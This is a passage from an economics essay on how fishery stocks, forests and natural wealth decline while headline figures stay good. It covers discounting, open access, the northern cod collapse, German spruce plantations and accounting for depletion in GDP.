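| Infinite | 0 | 200 |

Once fishing costs are included, an owner with a 40% discount rate, who would otherwise have fished out the stock, keeps 370 tonnes. Even an owner with no concern for the future stops at 200 tonnes, because below that a tonne costs more to catch than it sells for. Many fishery policies name maximum sustainable yield as their goal, but it is strictly the best aim only if fishing is free and the discount rate is zero. Otherwise, as Morey remarks, it would be a coincidence if the best stock were the one that gives the largest catch.

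Other economists have narrowed the case for extinction further. In an earlier model, it was best to exterminate a species that grew slowly enough, but Sinn (1982) found that this result disappeared under the more usual assumption about harvesting. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, let the benefit vary non-linearly with the size of the catch. They found that when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, extinction was best only if the starting stock was small.

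Economists disagree about how much the cost of fishing protects fish stocks in practice. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* that owners would not exterminate fish even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues disputed this. For a species that gathers in dense schools, the cost of catching a tonne may hardly rise as the stock falls, and in that case the middle column is closer to the truth.

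### Open access

A patient owner leaves fish in the water because she expects to catch them or their offspring later, but nobody can expect this where anyone may fish. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of the problems people described as depletion or overexploitation arose because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning the money left from selling the fish after paying the full cost of catching them.

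In the example with costs, a stock of 600 tonnes gives a yearly catch of 96 tonnes, which sells for 96 and costs 32 to catch. This leaves a profit of 64. An owner would keep that profit. With open access, it attracts more boats until the stock falls to 200 tonnes, where a tonne costs as much to catch as it sells for. The whole fleet then lands only 64 tonnes a year, which sell for 64 and cost 64 to catch, so no one makes a profit.

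Even if every crew knew the exact size of the stock, they would have little reason to leave fish in the sea. If fifty similar boats share the fishery, a boat that leaves a tonne in the sea can expect to recover about a fiftieth of what that tonne will later be worth, so the effective shadow price for that boat is about a fiftieth of the true one.

Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes two American government biologists who explained this in 1919, writing about the Alaskan canneries. They wrote that whatever one canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans". Karpoff adds that two competitors are enough to cause at least some waste.

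Morey describes the crews as acting as if their discount rate were infinite, which is why the stock ends at the 200 tonnes in the last row of the table. But he says they may care a great deal about the future and ignore it because they can't affect it. Making each of them more patient would therefore not change the outcome, although it would make a large difference to what Clark's owner does.

Karpoff notes that profit under open access disappears completely only if all crews have the same costs. Otherwise, the more efficient crews keep some of it. The fleet also may not settle at 200 tonnes. Morey points out that if boats enter quickly when fishing pays but leave slowly when it stops paying, perhaps because their owners have no other use for them, the fleet can overshoot and destroy the stock on the way. Gordon's name for the situation, "common property", is also misleading. Bishop objects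 that people have managed resources successfully under common-property institutions since before recorded history. Such institutions usually have rules about who may take what, and open access is destructive because it has no such rules.

In *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) went through Gordon's and Schaefer's letters. As far as they can tell, Gordon did not know of Schaefer's work when he wrote his article and asked for a copy of it only afterwards. They conclude that textbooks are wrong when they present this theory as the Gordon–Schaefer model and say that Gordon added prices and costs to Schaefer's biology, as they often do. Gordon's equations do not include time and only pair larger landings with a smaller fish population. Schaefer objected to this and added the growth of the stock in 1957.

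Under Gordon's equation, each level of landings corresponds to one population, but under logistic growth a catch of 64 tonnes a year can continue indefinitely from a stock of either 200 or 800 tonnes. In the example, the fleet makes no profit at the smaller stock and a profit of 48 at the larger one, so anyone who judges the fishery by its catch will miss the difference.

### What a patient maximiser protects

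Suppose one manager controls the fishery, expects to stay for good and values next year's catch as much as this year's, but still cares only about catch. If fishing is free, he keeps the stock at 500 tonnes, even if nobody has told him to look after the fish. He has no reason to spare the seabirds, however much he values future catches, because keeping them off the nets takes an hour a day and never brings him more fish.

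The birds may even be worse off under the patient manager, whose nets will be in the water indefinitely. The impatient manager's fleet, which takes 150 tonnes a year, runs out of fish after eight years, and any birds that survive until then can recover.

The manager protects even the fish only as much as the catch requires. An unfished stock would be 1,000 tonnes, and a town that likes having cod in the bay might want 800, but the manager has no reason to keep 300 of those 800 tonnes.

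His protection of the fish also depends on his being right about how they grow. Some populations collapse below a certain size, perhaps because the fish can no longer find one another to spawn, and dwindle to nothing even if everyone stops fishing. Suppose the logistic equation holds down to 400 tonnes and the stock collapses below that. A manager with a discount rate of zero keeps the stock at 500 tonnes, safely above the threshold. An owner with a discount rate of 10% aims for 375 tonnes, as before, and destroys the fishery by following a plan that would have been best if the equation had held at every size.

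By her own reckoning, fishing down to 375 tonnes instead of stopping at 400 was worth only an extra 2.5 tonnes in present value, out of about 1,160. It lost her a future catch worth some 940 tonnes, less whatever she could salvage from the dying stock. Even if she could have sold all 375 remaining tonnes, a one-in-200 chance that the threshold lay between 375 and 400 would have made it better to stop at 400. She would probably have been more careful if she had considered that possibility at all. But her model had no threshold, so more patience would have helped only by happening to keep her further away from it.

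Without a threshold, the same mistake is much less serious. Under the logistic equation, even the 31 tonnes left after seven years at 150 would grow back past 375 in the ninth year without fishing. A patient manager who misjudges such a stock can wait for it to recover and try again, but waiting doesn't help once a stock has fallen below a threshold.

Even an owner who knows about the threshold may fish the stock to extinction. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper considers a sole owner whose stock has a minimum viable size. If the starting stock is small enough, harvesting it to extinction is most profitable whatever the discount rate. The clearest case is a stock already below the threshold. The fish will die out anyway, so an owner who values only the catch does best to land them all first. Someone who also valued the living fish would presumably try to breed them.

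Costs can prevent extinction, but only if fishing becomes unprofitable while the population can still recover. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, finds that the possibility of extinction depends entirely on how the smallest viable population compares with the smallest population worth fishing. In the example with costs, fishing stops being profitable at 200 tonnes. If the crews stop there, a species that can recover from 100 tonnes survives open access, but one that needs 250 tonnes does not.

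A maximiser that doesn't know about a dependency will protect it no more than an attribute its objective omits. If the crews find shoals by watching the birds and the manager has never noticed, he will drown the birds to save an hour a day, even if he wants to maximise the catch over many years.

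## Why the figures stay good while the resource declines

In the logistic example, the manager caught 150 tonnes every year for seven years while the stock fell from 500 tonnes to 31. The catch figure stayed steady because it counts depletion of the stock as yield. People who depend on a fishery therefore tend to watch a second figure, the catch per hour or per day of fishing, which should fall as fish get scarcer. It often falls too little, because boats go wherever the fish are still dense. Some of the damage also takes years to show in either figure, because young fish are too small to catch.

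The northern cod off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland illustrate all three. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, puts the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tons a year, with no obvious sign of decline in the cod. Large foreign trawlers then arrived, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, cite models that put the historic stock at 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes, and they think a fleet could probably take about a tenth of it each year. On those figures, the stock could replace at most 350,000 tonnes a year, so more than half of the record catch depleted it.

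### Hyperstability

Suppose a fleet's catch rate, the weight of fish it lands per hour of fishing, follows the equation

catch rate = *q* × *S*^β

where *S* is the stock and *q* depends on the boats and their gear. If β is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock and makes a good index of it. If β is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. (With β above 1 it falls faster, and the stock looks worse than it is.)

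| Stock left | Catch rate if β = 1 | Catch rate if β = 0.5 | Catch rate if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 50% |

If β is 0.3, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish still gives half the old catch rate. An assessor who assumes that β is 1 will conclude that half the fish are left, which is five times the true number.

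Hyperstability can arise when fish gather together as their numbers fall and fishing crews know where to find them. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of fish are spread evenly over 100 squares of sea, with 10 tonnes in each. If the stock falls to 100 tonnes and the survivors gather in ten squares, each of those still holds 10 tonnes, so crews who know where to look will catch as much per hour as before. A research vessel that tows its net in randomly chosen squares would find fish in only one out of ten, and its average catch would fall by 90%.

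An hour of fishing also removes a larger share of a stock like this as the stock shrinks. With β at 0.3 and a tenth of the fish left, an hour brings in half as many tonnes as it used to, but those tonnes are five times as large a share of what remains. Rising costs also protect the stock less. If the cost of catching a tonne is inversely proportional to the catch rate, it only doubles when 90% of the fish have gone, whereas with β at 1 it would rise tenfold.

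In practice, *q* also changes as crews learn the grounds and owners buy better sonar, so the catch rate can rise while the stock stays the same. A rising *q* and a low β can both make a declining stock look healthy, and nobody can tell them apart without a separate estimate of the number of fish.

### How catch rates entered the cod quotas

In 1977 Canada took over management of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast, and Canadian boats largely replaced the foreign fleets. The federal fisheries department wanted the cod to recover, so it aimed to limit the catch to about 20% of the exploitable stock each year. Under this rule, if the department estimated the stock at twice its true size, it would set the quota at double the catch it intended.

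The department's scientists estimated the stock by working backwards from the catches. Once a generation of fish has passed through the fishery, the number landed at each age shows roughly how many there were. For generations still in the sea, the scientists needed to know what share the fleet had just taken. Harris explains that if a catch of 150,000 tons is 25% of the stock, the stock is 600,000 tons, but if it is only 15%, the stock is a million tons. To settle on a share, they compared their estimates with an index of abundance.

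In *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, Murphy and Shelton (1997) list the indices used each year. In 1978 and 1979 the scientists used the fishing effort of offshore fleets, and from 1980 they used trawler catch rates adjusted for differences in vessel, area and season. In 1983 catch rates were the only index. In several later years the scientists made one estimate from catch rates and another from the department's research surveys, and averaged the resulting fishing mortalities. They relied on the surveys alone only in May and June 1992.

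Harris chaired a panel that reviewed these estimates for the fisheries minister. It found that Canadian trawlers had become much more efficient between 1980 and 1985, and that the scientists, when they had only a few years of data, had read the higher catch rates as growth in the stock. Fishing mortality measures how fast a fleet removes fish. In the panel's report, an analysis using catch rates from 1978 onwards put fishing mortality among the older fish in 1988 at 0.34, or about 29% a year if nothing else killed them. Starting in 1985 instead raised the estimate to 0.57, or about 43%.

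The panel concluded that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the target. Even so, it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, because the total weight of cod had been roughly steady since 1984. It was more worried that the number of fish was falling. Fewer young cod were joining the stock, and the weight held up only because strong older generations were still growing. The panel wanted fishing mortality cut from at least 0.45 to 0.30 at once, and to 0.20 as soon as feasible.

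Instead, the stock collapsed. By the time Canada imposed a moratorium in July 1992, the weight of spawning fish had fallen nearly 100-fold, according to *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years.

In the last years before the closure, the cod had crowded together. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries*, report that in 1990 about 450,000 tonnes of cod were within about 7,000 square kilometres, and that the fleet had concentrated there too. Rose and colleagues found densities in the south four times those of the 1980s. While the stock as a whole declined, every index in the south rose, including those from trawl surveys and sonar. Even research surveys would therefore miss the decline unless they also covered the north, where the cod were disappearing.

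### The delay between damage and signal

If a fleet catches cod from the age of five, its catch this year depends on how many young survived from the spawning five years ago. If the fleet halves the number of spawning fish today, it may see no effect on its catch for five years. If it then stops depleting them, it may wait another five years to see any improvement.

Inshore catches of northern cod lagged behind the stock in roughly this way. They fell between 1982 and 1987, and many people later took this as evidence that inshore fishermen had noticed the decline before scientists did. Harris thought the fishermen's growing scepticism should have been a warning. Murphy and Shelton disagree, attributing the poor catches to the small number of cod born in 1976 and 1977. Their figures show the stock growing between 1980 and 1985. Inshore catches recovered once the more numerous cod born from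 1980 to 1982 were big enough to catch. In much of the region, fishermen using cod traps (large fixed nets) did very well until just before the moratorium, helped by young fish born in 1986 and 1987. Inshore catches therefore began to fall while the stock was still growing, and had recovered by the time it was about to collapse.

### Whether catch rates were to blame

The usual lessons from the collapse are that commercial catch rates are likely to overestimate a shrinking stock, that surveys independent of the fleet are worth paying for, and that even a fish that lays enormous numbers of eggs can end up with too few young. So managers should aim for lower catches than they once thought safe, especially when they are unsure of the stock.

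In 1994, Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued that reliance on catch rates was one of two main causes of the overfishing. They also argued that the catch rate was roughly proportional to the stock raised to the power of 0.4 or 0.5. With those exponents, a 90% fall in the stock would lower the catch rate by only 60 to 68%.

Murphy and Shelton reply that the department never used the data in the form that Hutchings and Myers analysed, which combined fish of all ages and, in one of their two comparisons, used catch rates unadjusted for season or area. Using the adjusted catch rates for each age, Murphy and Shelton found that a straight line fitted the relation between catch rate and stock about as well as a curve until 1988. In 1989 and 1990 the catch rate was too high for the stock. They think either more powerful fishing or the crowding of the cod could explain this. They also found a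 clear break after 1977, when one fleet replaced another, and they concede that joining the two series was a mistake.

The department badly overestimated the stock in 1987, mainly because the 1986 research survey was abnormally high. The trawlers' catch rate had hardly changed that year, and later estimates suggest that the catch rate was right.

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, estimated the past stock from survey data alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. He found that catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock was a significant factor in the collapse.

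Murphy and Shelton worked for the department they were defending, but they give specific reasons for doubting a fixed hyperstability curve. Even they accept that catch rates stayed high as the stock fell in the late 1980s. The northern cod case is good evidence that catch rates can hide a decline, but weaker evidence that the hidden decline caused the collapse.

### Fishing or environmental change

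The sea off Newfoundland was close to its coldest on record in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, over 90% would die in a year even without any fishing. The peak estimate may be too high, since unreported catches can show up in a model as natural deaths.

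Winters and Brattey (1998), in *Considerations on the Demise or Otherwise of Northern Cod*, compared three explanations. Overfishing might have steadily reduced the stock from the mid-1980s without anyone noticing, natural deaths might have soared in the early 1990s, or the cod might have started wintering outside the surveyed area. They rejected undetected overfishing because trap catches and tagging suggested a stable stock until the early 1990s. Gillnet catches, which consist of older fish, fit this less well because they fell sharply in 1991, but Winters and Brattey thought heavy coastal ice might explain the drop.

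Those who blame fishing can point to 20 North Atlantic cod stocks in which fishing mortality was very high before their numbers reached their lowest. Even at low numbers, the remaining spawners could produce many potential replacements. According to the department's 2026 assessment, fishing also killed more adult northern cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s.

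Rose and colleagues argue that decades of overfishing had already weakened the stock, and that cold water and the retreat of the capelin then helped drive the cod south, where Canadian and foreign fleets could catch them more easily. Two findings suggest that the cod did move, contrary to Hutchings's earlier argument that they stayed put and fleets simply fished out the north first. The distribution changed even where no one was fishing, and cod caught in the south had as many vertebrae and produced as much natural antifreeze as northern fish.

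This account seems the most plausible, but it doesn't justify the quotas, because managers need to leave some margin for years when worse conditions slow the stock's growth.

### The stock in 2026

The 2026 assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (95% confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000), compared with 338,000 tonnes in 2024, the year Canada lifted the moratorium. The department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone", which begins at 80% of the spawning stock that would support the maximum sustainable yield.

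In June 2026 the Canadian government raised the commercial catch limit for northern cod from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12%. By comparison, Hakai Magazine reports a model in which careful management after the foreign trawlers left could have sustained catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year.

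Some of the old problems remain. The department's scientists have repeatedly lowered the level that counts as healthy, partly because the cod are smaller for their age. They acknowledge that the stock's status has therefore improved more than the weight of fish alone would justify. Catches have risen, but fishermen have not returned more tags from marked fish. The scientists do not know why, and they left out the tagging data since 2020 because it conflicted with the other data. The 2025 survey was incomplete, and nobody directly measures the recreational catch.

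Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, wanted total removals held at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer. Oceana Canada, in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), estimates that total removals will now exceed 65,000 tonnes. The department projects a 36% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if removals stay at 42,867 tonnes, and a 44% chance if they rise to 64,301 tonnes. The increase in removals adds a moderate risk if the department's model is right, but most of the objections are about whether the model is right.

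### Planted spruce in Germany

A forest's decline can go unnoticed for much longer, because a spruce may take 80 or 100 years to reach harvest. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how German foresters from the late eighteenth century came to treat a forest as a volume of timber. They replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, all the same age. The first planting grew very well, but the second often did worse.

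Scott argues that the first spruces drew partly on soil fertility that the old mixed forest had built up. The needles of a pure spruce stand rot slowly, which disrupts the return of nutrients to the soil. If he is right, the timber from the first rotation (one cycle of planting and felling) came partly from depleting the soil, a loss that no forester's accounts recorded. Scott relies on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly reduced production by 20 to 30%.

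Growth records support this only in part. In 1923 Eilhard Wiedemann documented poor growth among replanted spruce in Saxony. But Julian Evans reviewed the evidence on plantations in 1999 and attributed the poor growth mainly to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. He reported that young spruce stands in Saxony and Thuringia were growing more vigorously than similar stands had 50 or 100 years earlier. He also cited a Danish comparison that found no great reduction in the second rotation.

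The longest records are evidence against a general decline. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch and colleagues, 2014) uses experimental plots measured since the nineteenth century. It found that spruce and beech stands were adding 10 to 30% more volume a year than comparable stands in 1960, and it attributes the increase mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons. The soil could still have been damaged, because a better climate could more than make up for the damage, just as good cod generations made up for heavy fishing until about 1984. But Scott's pattern is not a reliable rule for German spruce.

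Volume also omits changes in wood density. In a later study of long-term plots, Pretzsch and colleagues found that wood had become 8 to 12% less dense since 1900, so a cubic metre now contains less mass. Growth doesn't measure how well a stand will survive a bad year either. After the 2018 drought, bark beetles killed spruce over large parts of Germany, including stands that had grown well until then.

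### What an observer could have measured earlier

For the cod, much of the evidence already existed. The department had run surveys at randomly chosen positions since 1978. These surveys required research ships and still gave erratic results, as in 1986, so more tows each year would have helped. Observers were also recording where Canadian trawlers fished, covering about a fifth of vessel-days before 1987 and nearly all of the winter fishery afterwards. Mapping how much of the sea still produced good catches would have required little beyond the analysis. A shrinking area would have been a reason to distrust the catch rate, though it could not have shown by itself whether the cod were dying or moving. The number of young fish was another early sign, and Harris's panel had noticed it by 1990.

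Acting on such evidence would have been much more expensive than collecting it. The panel's first step, from 0.45 to 0.30, would have cut the next year's catch by over a quarter in coastal communities that the panel described as utterly dependent on cod. Those communities would have lost just as much if the alarm had been false.

Foresters could have compared the height of young spruce in the second rotation with the height of first-rotation spruce at the same age. This takes a few decades instead of a century and costs little, provided someone kept the earlier measurements. During the first rotation they had no earlier spruce to compare with, so they would have had to sample the soil repeatedly or keep some of the old mixed forest alongside the spruce. Keeping it would have meant giving up the extra timber from that land for a whole rotation to test for a loss that most of them had no reason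 to expect.

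## GDP and the depletion of natural wealth

Countries can report a good year by selling natural resources faster than they grow back. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year, minus the supplies that producers use up. When a company fells a tree and sells the timber, nearly the whole price enters GDP as wages and profit, with no deduction for the loss of the tree. Statisticians estimate how much factories and lorries wear out and subtract that from GDP to get net domestic product. Until 2025, the international rules for national accounts made no such deduction for forests, mines or fish.

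In *What Can Policymakers Learn From Natural Resource Accounting?*, the economist Robert Repetto traces the national accounts' omission of natural resource losses to their basis in the theory of John Maynard Keynes, who wanted to explain the mass unemployment of the 1930s and had little reason to worry about scarce resources. In Repetto's example, a farmer sells the timber in his woods to pay for a new barn. The farmer's own books record both the new barn and the loss of the woods. The national accounts record the income from the timber and the investment in the barn, but not the loss. If he spends the money on a winter holiday instead, he is poorer, but the national accounts still show only a gain.

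Repetto gives the real case of Kiribati, a Pacific republic that lived largely on phosphate mining. Mining kept its GDP high until the deposits ran out in the 1970s. Income and government revenue then fell drastically because the country had invested far too little of its mining income in anything that could replace the mines.

### Gross and net product in a small economy

Suppose a country has a forest with 400 million cubic metres of timber, which grows by 5% a year. Each cubic metre sells for $10 and costs $4 in wages to fell and deliver, leaving a rent of $6. Everyone already has a job, so each extra $4 of logging wages reduces output elsewhere by $4. For simplicity, factories never wear out. In the first year loggers cut only as much as the forest grows, and they cut more each year after that.

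| Year | Forest at start (million m³) | Growth (million m³) | Felled (million m³) | GDP ($ million) | Depletion ($ million) | GDP minus depletion ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 40 | 1,120 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 380 | 19 | 50 | 1,180 | 186 | 994 |
| 4 | 349 | 17 | 60 | 1,240 | 255 | 985 |

Depletion is how much the forest shrinks multiplied by the $6 rent. Over the four years, GDP rises by 24%, while product net of depletion falls by 1.5%. The net figure stays the same in year 2 because the country has exchanged $120 million of trees for $120 million of money. It falls from year 3 because a smaller forest grows less. If the loggers go back to felling only as much as the forest grows in year 5, GDP drops to $972 million, $28 million below where it started.

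Whether the country made a mistake depends on what it did with the money. Depletion over the three years comes to $561 million. Investing that amount at 5% would earn $28 million a year, exactly enough to make up for the lost growth. If people spent all the money, there would be no investment income to offset the loss.

### What net product measures

In 1976 the American economist Martin Weitzman gave net product a precise meaning. His result, in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman, 1976), concerns

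net product = consumption + *p* × net investment

where net investment is the change in the capital stock and *p* is its shadow price, like λ in the fishery. With several kinds of capital, including forests and fish, each has its own price and its own term in the sum. Weitzman showed that net product equals a particular constant level of consumption, the one with the same present value as the consumption that the economy will actually have from now on.

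Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, derives this for an economy with one consumption good and one capital good. The main step is that net product grows at the rate

ρ × (net product − consumption)

where ρ is the discount rate. Whatever people don't consume becomes new capital, and new capital earns a return of ρ. The forest economy follows the same equation if people consume the whole of GDP and ρ is 5%. In year 2 they consume $120 million more than net product, and 5% of that is $6 million, which is how far net product falls in year 3. If they consumed exactly their net product, it would stay where it was. This is the sense in which net product indicates sustainable consumption.

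The result is weaker than it sounds, because two paths with the same present value can be very different to live through. A country with thirty rich years followed by poverty could have the same net product at the start as a country with a steady income between those two levels. Discounting makes this worse, because at 5% a year, $100 of consumption fifty years from now counts for less than $9 today.

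The assumptions are also strong. Asheim's *Can NNP be used for welfare comparisons?* (2006) singles out two, that welfare is the sum of people's utility over time, discounted at a constant rate, and that utility at any moment equals the value of what people consume. The accounts must also include every kind of capital that affects future production, and in Weitzman's own setting the economy makes the best use of all of it. Weitzman and Löfgren's *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (1997) calls green net product an exact measure of an economy's future power to consume, but only if technology doesn't change with time. If technology improves on its own, an economy can consume more later than its present capital would suggest.

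Asheim drops some of these assumptions, including the one about best use, and finds that growth in net product can still show that welfare is improving. This holds only if statisticians let the prices of net investment change from year to year and correct only for consumer prices. He suspects that in practice they use an index covering both consumption and investment, which cancels out changes in the value of capital. Those changes can be large for a declining resource, as they were for the fish in the logistic example.

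His framework also provides a simpler test. Welfare is rising if total net investment in all kinds of capital, valued at shadow prices, is positive. In the forest economy, net investment is negative from year 2, a year before net product falls.

### Investing the rent

In 1977 the Canadian economist John Hartwick derived a rule for countries that live on an exhaustible resource. He showed that a country can keep its consumption constant while it uses up a mineral, provided it invests all the rent from the mineral in produced capital such as machines and buildings.

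To see why, suppose a country extracts *R* tonnes a year at a rent of *q* per tonne, so it invests *qR*. Capital earns a return of *r*. Mine owners will be content to hold some ore and sell some only if *q* also rises at the rate *r*, since otherwise they would do better to sell everything now or to wait. Over a short period, two things then change:

- Output changes by *r* × *qR*, from the new machines, plus *q* × the change in *R*, because the country has less ore to work with.
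- Investment changes by *R* × the rise in *q*, which is also *r* × *qR*, plus *q* × the change in *R*.

The two changes are equal. Consumption is output minus investment, so it stays the same. In Weitzman's formula, the new machines are worth exactly as much as the extracted ore, so net investment is zero and the country consumes its whole net product. Because a forest grows, the country only has to invest the rent on the timber it fells beyond that growth, which was $561 million in the example.

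Whether this can continue for ever depends on how well machines can replace ore. In 1974 Robert Solow studied a case where they can. Suppose output is proportional to *K*^0.3 × *R*^0.1, where *K* is produced capital and *R* is the ore used. If capital doubles, the country can maintain its output with an eighth of the ore. As capital keeps growing, the amount of ore needed shrinks fast enough for a finite deposit to last for ever. If the exponent on ore were the larger of the two, any deposit would eventually run out. Capital cannot replace some other resources, such as fish stocks, because even a larger fleet catches nothing once the fish are gone.

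### Indonesia from 1970 to 1984

Repetto and his colleagues tried out such accounts for Indonesia's petroleum, timber and soil in *Wasting Assets*, a 1989 World Resources Institute report. For timber, they began each year with the volume of standing wood, added growth and replanting, and subtracted what loggers, farmers and fires had removed. In 1970 the forests gained about 53 million cubic metres and lost about 116 million. Loggers took only 10 million of that, and land clearing accounted for most of the rest. The researchers then multiplied these volumes by the rent per cubic metre, which was $6 for harvested logs and $3.78 for other wood, and arrived at a loss of $263 million for the year.

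With all three resources included, the result was striking. According to Repetto, Indonesia's GDP grew by 7.7% a year between 1970 and 1984, while product net of depletion grew by only 3.9%. He concludes that half the recorded growth came from running down natural assets. (Repetto, in a 1990 article also called *Wasting Assets*, gives GDP growth of 7.1% a year for 1971 to 1984.)

The 3.9% figure is less reliable than it looks. The timber account uses the same figure for deforestation, 99 million cubic metres, in every year from 1970 to 1980, and a single figure for forest growth throughout, so these are assumptions rather than yearly measurements. Petroleum is a bigger problem because the researchers counted new reserves as additions to the stock. In a few of the years, additions exceeded all the depletion, and net product was higher than GDP. Large discoveries early in a period raise the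 starting level of net product and make its later growth look slower. *Evaluation of natural resources depletion in Indonesia*, which covers 1970 to 1990, found that petroleum depletion and discoveries roughly balanced. It agrees with Repetto's accounts that forests outside Java shrank, more because of deforestation than logging.

The accounts left out natural gas, coal, copper, tin, nickel and fisheries. Repetto expected that including them would inevitably widen the gap. It might well have, but discoveries of gas or copper could also have narrowed it. The study is good evidence that depletion was large enough to change how one judges Indonesia's record, but weaker evidence for the exact rate.

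Under Hartwick's rule, depletion would be acceptable if Indonesia had invested the proceeds. Gross investment rose from 8% of GDP in 1965 to 26% in 1986, but Repetto found that in most years depletion offset much of it. A later Indonesian study found that the government had recently collected only 10 to 15% of the rent from its forests and had lost about $2 billion a year to the companies that held logging concessions.

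LPEM (2023), an economics institute at the University of Indonesia, finds that since 1995 the country's produced capital and human capital (the skills and health of its workers) have both doubled, while its natural capital has not grown. It infers that Indonesia has been drawing on nature to build up the other two, and calls this a valid approach that many rich countries have also used. The flat total is weak evidence of that on its own, since it could also result from rising farmland values offsetting falling timber stocks. The new wealth also seems to earn less than the old. LPEM's *Comprehensive Wealth in Indonesia* (2024) calculates that income in 2020 would have been 42% higher if the country had kept the rate of return it earned on its wealth in 1995.

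### Global wealth accounts

The World Bank and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) both publish wealth estimates for most of the world. The 2024 edition of the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* estimates that real wealth per person was about 21% higher in 2020 than in 1995. This total includes produced, human and natural capital, so it can rise while one of them falls. That happened between 1992 and 2014, according to UNEP figures reported by the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta in his 2021 review for the British Treasury. Produced capital per person doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13%, but natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%.

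Part of that last fall is due to population, which grew by about a third over the period. That growth alone would cut any fixed stock per person by about a quarter. The rest of the fall implies that the stock itself shrank by roughly a fifth. These are monetary estimates, and they depend on how UNEP's researchers valued each forest or fishery.

### The 2025 accounting standard

Most countries calculate GDP using the System of National Accounts, a standard that the UN's Statistical Commission revises every fifteen to twenty years. In 1990 Repetto called for the main accounts to include depletion within three to five years. The commission preferred to put it in optional "satellite" accounts, which few countries had the staff to compile.

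The main accounts changed only with the 2025 version, which the commission adopted that March. Under the previous standard, statisticians recorded depletion in the same account as losses from earthquakes and wars, so it did not reduce measured income. The new standard treats depletion as a cost of production, like the wear on machines. Net domestic product is therefore GDP minus depletion and wear, and the standard recommends that countries give net figures more prominence. GDP itself still deducts neither. In the forest economy, a statistical office would publish a gross figure of 1,240 and a net figure of 985 for year 4, though it is not yet clear which figure newspapers would report.

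Countries are due to fully implement the new version by 2030. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, in *Counting What Counts* (2026), welcomes it but expects many countries to find this difficult.

### The UN proposal of 2026

The UN Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025, after member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. Its report, published in May 2026, proposes 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, fourteen cover present well-being, such as household income, healthy life expectancy and loneliness, and six cover inequality and poverty. The last six measure whether a country is maintaining the capital that future well-being depends on. Nearly half of the 31 come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, which means many countries already collect that data.

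Nature appears in three places. The category of respect for the planet includes greenhouse gas emissions and an index of how intact a country's biodiversity is, because the expert group holds that nature has value apart from any economic benefit. Present well-being includes air pollution and safe drinking water, and capital includes environmental assets such as land, water, soil and minerals. This division is close to the distinction between omitted attributes and omitted dependencies. Even a perfect net product would deduct the loss of a felled forest only to the extent that the forest produced something people consume, so the biodiversity index is included to cover the rest of the loss.

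The capital indicators are the least developed. Only about 44% of countries have data on environmental assets, and the biodiversity index currently ends in 2014. The expert group wants statisticians to agree on common methods for wealth accounts and to explore shadow prices for environmental assets, with worldwide use in five to ten years. Its members could not agree on a headline number to report alongside GDP.

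Governments have not agreed on a headline number. According to the United Nations (2026) summary of responses, some respondents want none, others want a few, and others want a single index. After more than 160 submissions from states and other organisations, Spain circulated a paper in September 2026 setting out the elements of a possible agreement. The paper favours a small set of comparable indicators that each country can adapt. Spain and Malaysia lead the next phase from November 2026, which begins with consultations and is meant to end in a General Assembly resolution.

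### Whether the fault lies in GDP

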